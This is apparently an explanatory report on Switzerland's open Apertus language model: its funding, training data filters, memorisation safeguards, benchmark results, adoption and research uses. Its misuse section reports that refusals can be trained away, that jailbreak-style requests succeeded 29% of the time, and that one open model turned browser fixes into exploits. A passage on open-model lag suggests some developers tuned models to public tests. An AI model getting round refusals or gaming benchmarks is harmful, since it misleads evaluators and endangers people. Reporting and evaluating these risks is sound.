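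The cuts Mesot opposed were part of a broader reduction in funding. In March 2024 the ETH Domain expected about 100 million francs a year less than planned from 2025, plus a one-off cut of 100 million in 2025, according to the ETH Board's *Planned cuts in the ETH Domain affect strategically important projects* (2024). The board said that several nationally important research infrastructure projects could not go ahead. Mesot's warning about infrastructure therefore had a basis, although Alps itself opened six months later. In March 2025 the ETH Board was again under budget pressure, this time from Relief Package 27, a federal savings programme.

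Switzerland funds research in four-year periods. The current one, which includes money for Alps, ends in 2028, and the Science Council leaves open whether the government should keep funding Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative from 2029 to 2032. The Council recommends long-term funding that also covers staff and user support, because research grants pay only for short-term costs. One foreign centre cautioned that when computing time is free, some researchers may waste it while others with great ideas go without.

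By 2029 Alps will be more than four years old and Mesot will have left office, so it will be up to Dissertori to argue for the next machine and to decide whether ETH Zurich should insist on running it.

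## Transparent models and the test of Apertus

Apertus is Mesot's main evidence that universities can build AI as well as comment on it. In his January 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, he stressed that its developers had documented the architecture, weights, training data and methods. In April he told the ETH Zurich Foundation that Apertus was an "open, transparent, comprehensible AI platform" based on Swiss and European values. Openness is the easiest of these claims to check because the developers have published so much.

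### Degrees of openness

Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* sorts models into three groups by what their developers release. It uses "open source" for what others call fully open.

| Kind of model | Examples | What the developer releases | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | GPT, Claude | Access through an app or interface | How the model answers |
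| Open-weight | Llama, Qwen | Weights, but not necessarily the data or full training code | Also its internal workings, and how it behaves after further training |
| Fully open | Apertus, OLMo | Weights, training data, code and methods | Also what it learned from, and whether the developers' account is accurate |

The difference matters when a benchmark leaks. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only show that the model remembers them. In their technical report on the first version of Apertus, EPFL and its partners explain how they looked for leaks in the data for fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions:

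1. They searched for training prompts that shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a benchmark question.
2. For each match, they added up all the overlapping passages, ignoring any shorter than five tokens.
3. If the overlap came to more than half of the benchmark question, they removed the training example.

One of these examples was a problem in English about simplifying a fraction with square roots in the denominator. A benchmark contained the same fraction with the instruction in Urdu. The overlap was 62%, so the team had to remove the example. A search for identical texts would have missed it, and the team found hundreds of translated problems like this.

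Nobody outside the company can run this search on a closed model. With an open-weight model, researchers can look for indirect signs, such as unusual confidence about the exact wording of a question. With Apertus, they can repeat the search, or try a stricter one, on the same data. Removing the leaks made little difference here, lowering the average over 13 benchmarks from 0.470 to 0.466.

### How the team built Apertus

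Apertus 1.0 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English. The evaluations cover 94 languages, so the models' quality in most of the others is unknown.

Training the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 of the GPUs in Alps, not counting failures and downtime. The team estimates that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU hours. If a GPU hour on Alps costs about 60 centimes, that comes to a little over 5 million francs before salaries and experiments, about a quarter of the ETH Domain's 20 million francs for the whole Swiss AI Initiative. A university that already has access to a public supercomputer can therefore afford a model of this size.

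Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. Most developers who respect these files check them only at the time of collection. The Apertus team looked up the files of up to two million of the largest sites in January 2025 and applied them to pages collected since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. Where the team could not find a file, it treated the site as usable.

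**Personal data.** The team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. The filter is fairly narrow because names and home addresses do not follow a pattern that a simple search can find.

**Memorisation.** A model normally learns by predicting every token in a text from the tokens before it. Apertus uses a method called Goldfish loss, which ignores about 2% of the tokens:

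L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P_θ(xᵢ | x_<i)

P_θ is the probability the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, Gᵢ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not ignored. A fixed rule uses the 50 tokens before each token to decide whether to ignore it, so an identical passage has the same gaps every time it appears. The model never learns to fill those gaps, which makes the passage hard for it to recite.

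To test this, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data, each between one and 128 times, and later asked the models to continue them. On average, the continuations were no closer to the original than for books outside the training data. But the models reproduced 22 of 10,672 extracts largely word for word, all from classics such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. These exist online in many versions, and a different line break is enough to move the gaps, so a model can learn from one copy the words hidden in another. A widely copied newspaper article could be reproduced in the same way.

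The team also excluded fine-tuning data with restrictive licences, which lowered the average benchmark score. The technical report gives the drop as 5.8%, but that figure seems to come from the column for a single bias test. The 13 scores in its table average 0.466 before the filter and 0.435 after it, a drop of nearly 7%. The score on one version of a general knowledge test halved.

Apertus's "Swiss" values come mainly from a charter of 11 articles, on subjects such as preventing harm, neutrality in collective decisions and keeping humans in control. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. Such high agreement suggests that the principles are uncontroversial, and people in many other countries would probably accept them too. To train Apertus on controversial questions, the team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company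 Alibaba, score possible answers against the charter.

### Results at release

These are some of the scores, in percent, that EPFL and its partners published for the fine-tuned models in September 2025:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) | Programming (MBPP) | Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | Knowledge of Switzerland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
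| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 18.2 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 63.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | 77.9 | 44.3 | 41.8 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 87.5 | 60.3 | 75.6 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 86.6 | 67.8 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Apertus was competitive with other fully open models. OLMo 2, with less than half as many parameters, was better at general knowledge and mathematics but worse at programming and regional knowledge. Apertus 70B was clearly behind open-weight models of its size on everything in the table, even questions about Switzerland. But it beat Llama 3.3 at translating between German and the six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss national language that has about 60,000 speakers and that few companies have a commercial reason to work on.

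The developers attributed the weak mathematics and programming partly to not yet having used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, although most competitors had. They also suspected that they had set the larger model's learning rate too low. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next version, found that doubling it worked better. Such details are useful to anyone planning a similar run.

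### Apertus 1.5 and its users

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Liip (2026), a digital agency in Zurich. The initiative trained the first model further to make this version, which also understands images and audio, can reason before it answers and handles inputs four times as long. Version 2.0 should follow in 2027.

The results are mixed. On a test of using software tools, the 70B model's score rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, close to that of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. On short factual questions, it gave made-up answers 59.6% of the time, up from 54.0%. In a test with documents of about 128,000 tokens, it scored 65.9%, against 94.9% for the much smaller open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B. The team trained the 70B model on only half the planned tokens to free computing time for the next project.

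Swissinfo reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Current AI, an international partnership for public AI, chose it for an experimental chatbot, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*.

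Apertus 1.5 could reach its largest audience through Proton's assistant Lumo, where tens of millions of people can select it. They can also choose to send anonymous feedback to the researchers. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project at ETH Zurich, told Anchisi that this feedback was "the one ingredient that open models have been missing".

Liip is more cautious. It found that Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better, but that its answers still go beyond the sources too often. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September.

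### How far behind it is, and whether that matters

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger than public tests show. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference could arise because some developers tuned their models to the public tests, or because questions leaked.

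So publishing weights does not in itself keep a model far from the frontier. Apertus is behind for other reasons, probably including less computing power, stricter rules on data and a late start with reinforcement learning.

Apertus's defenders say that critics are applying the wrong standard. According to Swissinfo, Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, told La Liberté that many people had misinterpreted the project's main aim, partly because several websites had turned Apertus into a chatbot. Schlag says that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected a Swiss ChatGPT, but it also limits how far Apertus supports Mesot's case. Apertus shows that universities can build a large model, but not that they can build a frontier one.

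It is harder to explain why anyone needs Apertus when companies give away better models. They do so often. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, covers ten new architectures from January and February alone. Ticino wanted to keep sensitive documents away from commercial providers, but it could have done that by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Artificialy says it prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, which is a good reason to choose it but has little to do with published training data.

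Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Full documentation also helps organisations that worry about copyright, because they can see which sources the team used and where its checks fell short. For some image collections, for example, Xu and colleagues could not apply website opt-outs because the data no longer showed which page an image came from.

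Supporters also say the project trains people to build such models. The report on Apertus 1.5 lists more than 100 contributors from eight Swiss institutions. Many may later move to companies, but they would have had few other places in Switzerland to train on a project of this size.

### Misuse and the problem of recall

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further and remove its safeguards. EPFL and its partners acknowledged this in 2025 and concluded that they could not rely on refusals to keep dangerous knowledge from users. For Apertus 1.5, the team removed the refusals from each candidate model and tested how useful the result would be for purposes such as making chemical or biological weapons. It also gave these versions to outside evaluators. This is a sensible test because it measures the kind of model a determined attacker would have.

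Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability rather than its training to behave well. Harmful requests, including known tricks for getting round refusals, succeeded 29% of the time with the 70B model. This is probably tolerable at the model's current level of capability, since criminals can download stronger models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that one of these stronger models, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

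But the defence weakens as Apertus improves, and the developers want it to improve. If a future version came close to the frontier, the universities would have to decide whether to publish it in full. Mesot does not discuss this in his two articles.

The team cannot recall a model either. People who download version 1.5 must accept a use policy and leave an email address, so the developers can at least contact them. If someone asks to have personal data deleted, the team updates its filters and aims to release new weights at least every six months, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The team advises users to switch to the new version but cannot delete the old copies.

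### Research that needed a fully open model

If science is a reason for universities to build open models, there should be studies that nobody could have done with a company's open weights. Some such studies exist, though Apertus was not always essential to them.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests copies of models that developers saved during training. Companies seldom publish such copies. Both Apertus and OLMo 3 switched back and forth between ways of answering, for example between what is true and what merely sounds true, while their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. One copy of OLMo 3 generalised better than another that had trained for longer. The main results use OLMo 3, and Apertus appears in an appendix as a second case. Apertus made the finding more convincing, but the study could have gone ahead without it. OLMo 3 comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute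 for AI, which shows that a fully open model does not have to come from a university.

Other research has influenced the development of Apertus itself. Researchers tried to detect made-up answers from the internal activity of the 8B model, using a method that had worked on Llama 3.1. It failed at first because the activity grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After they corrected for this, the method worked well, and the finding led the Apertus team to revisit part of its training recipe. Outsiders could have found the fault from the weights alone, but only the developers could change the next training run. The team also says it does not claim to understand how its models work internally, so Mesot's word "comprehensible" applies more to how the models were made than to the models themselves.

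The memorisation experiment is the strongest example. The researchers had to decide before training which book extracts to plant and how often to repeat them, and they needed a large model to test whether Goldfish loss still worked at that scale. They could not have done this with a finished model, however open it was.
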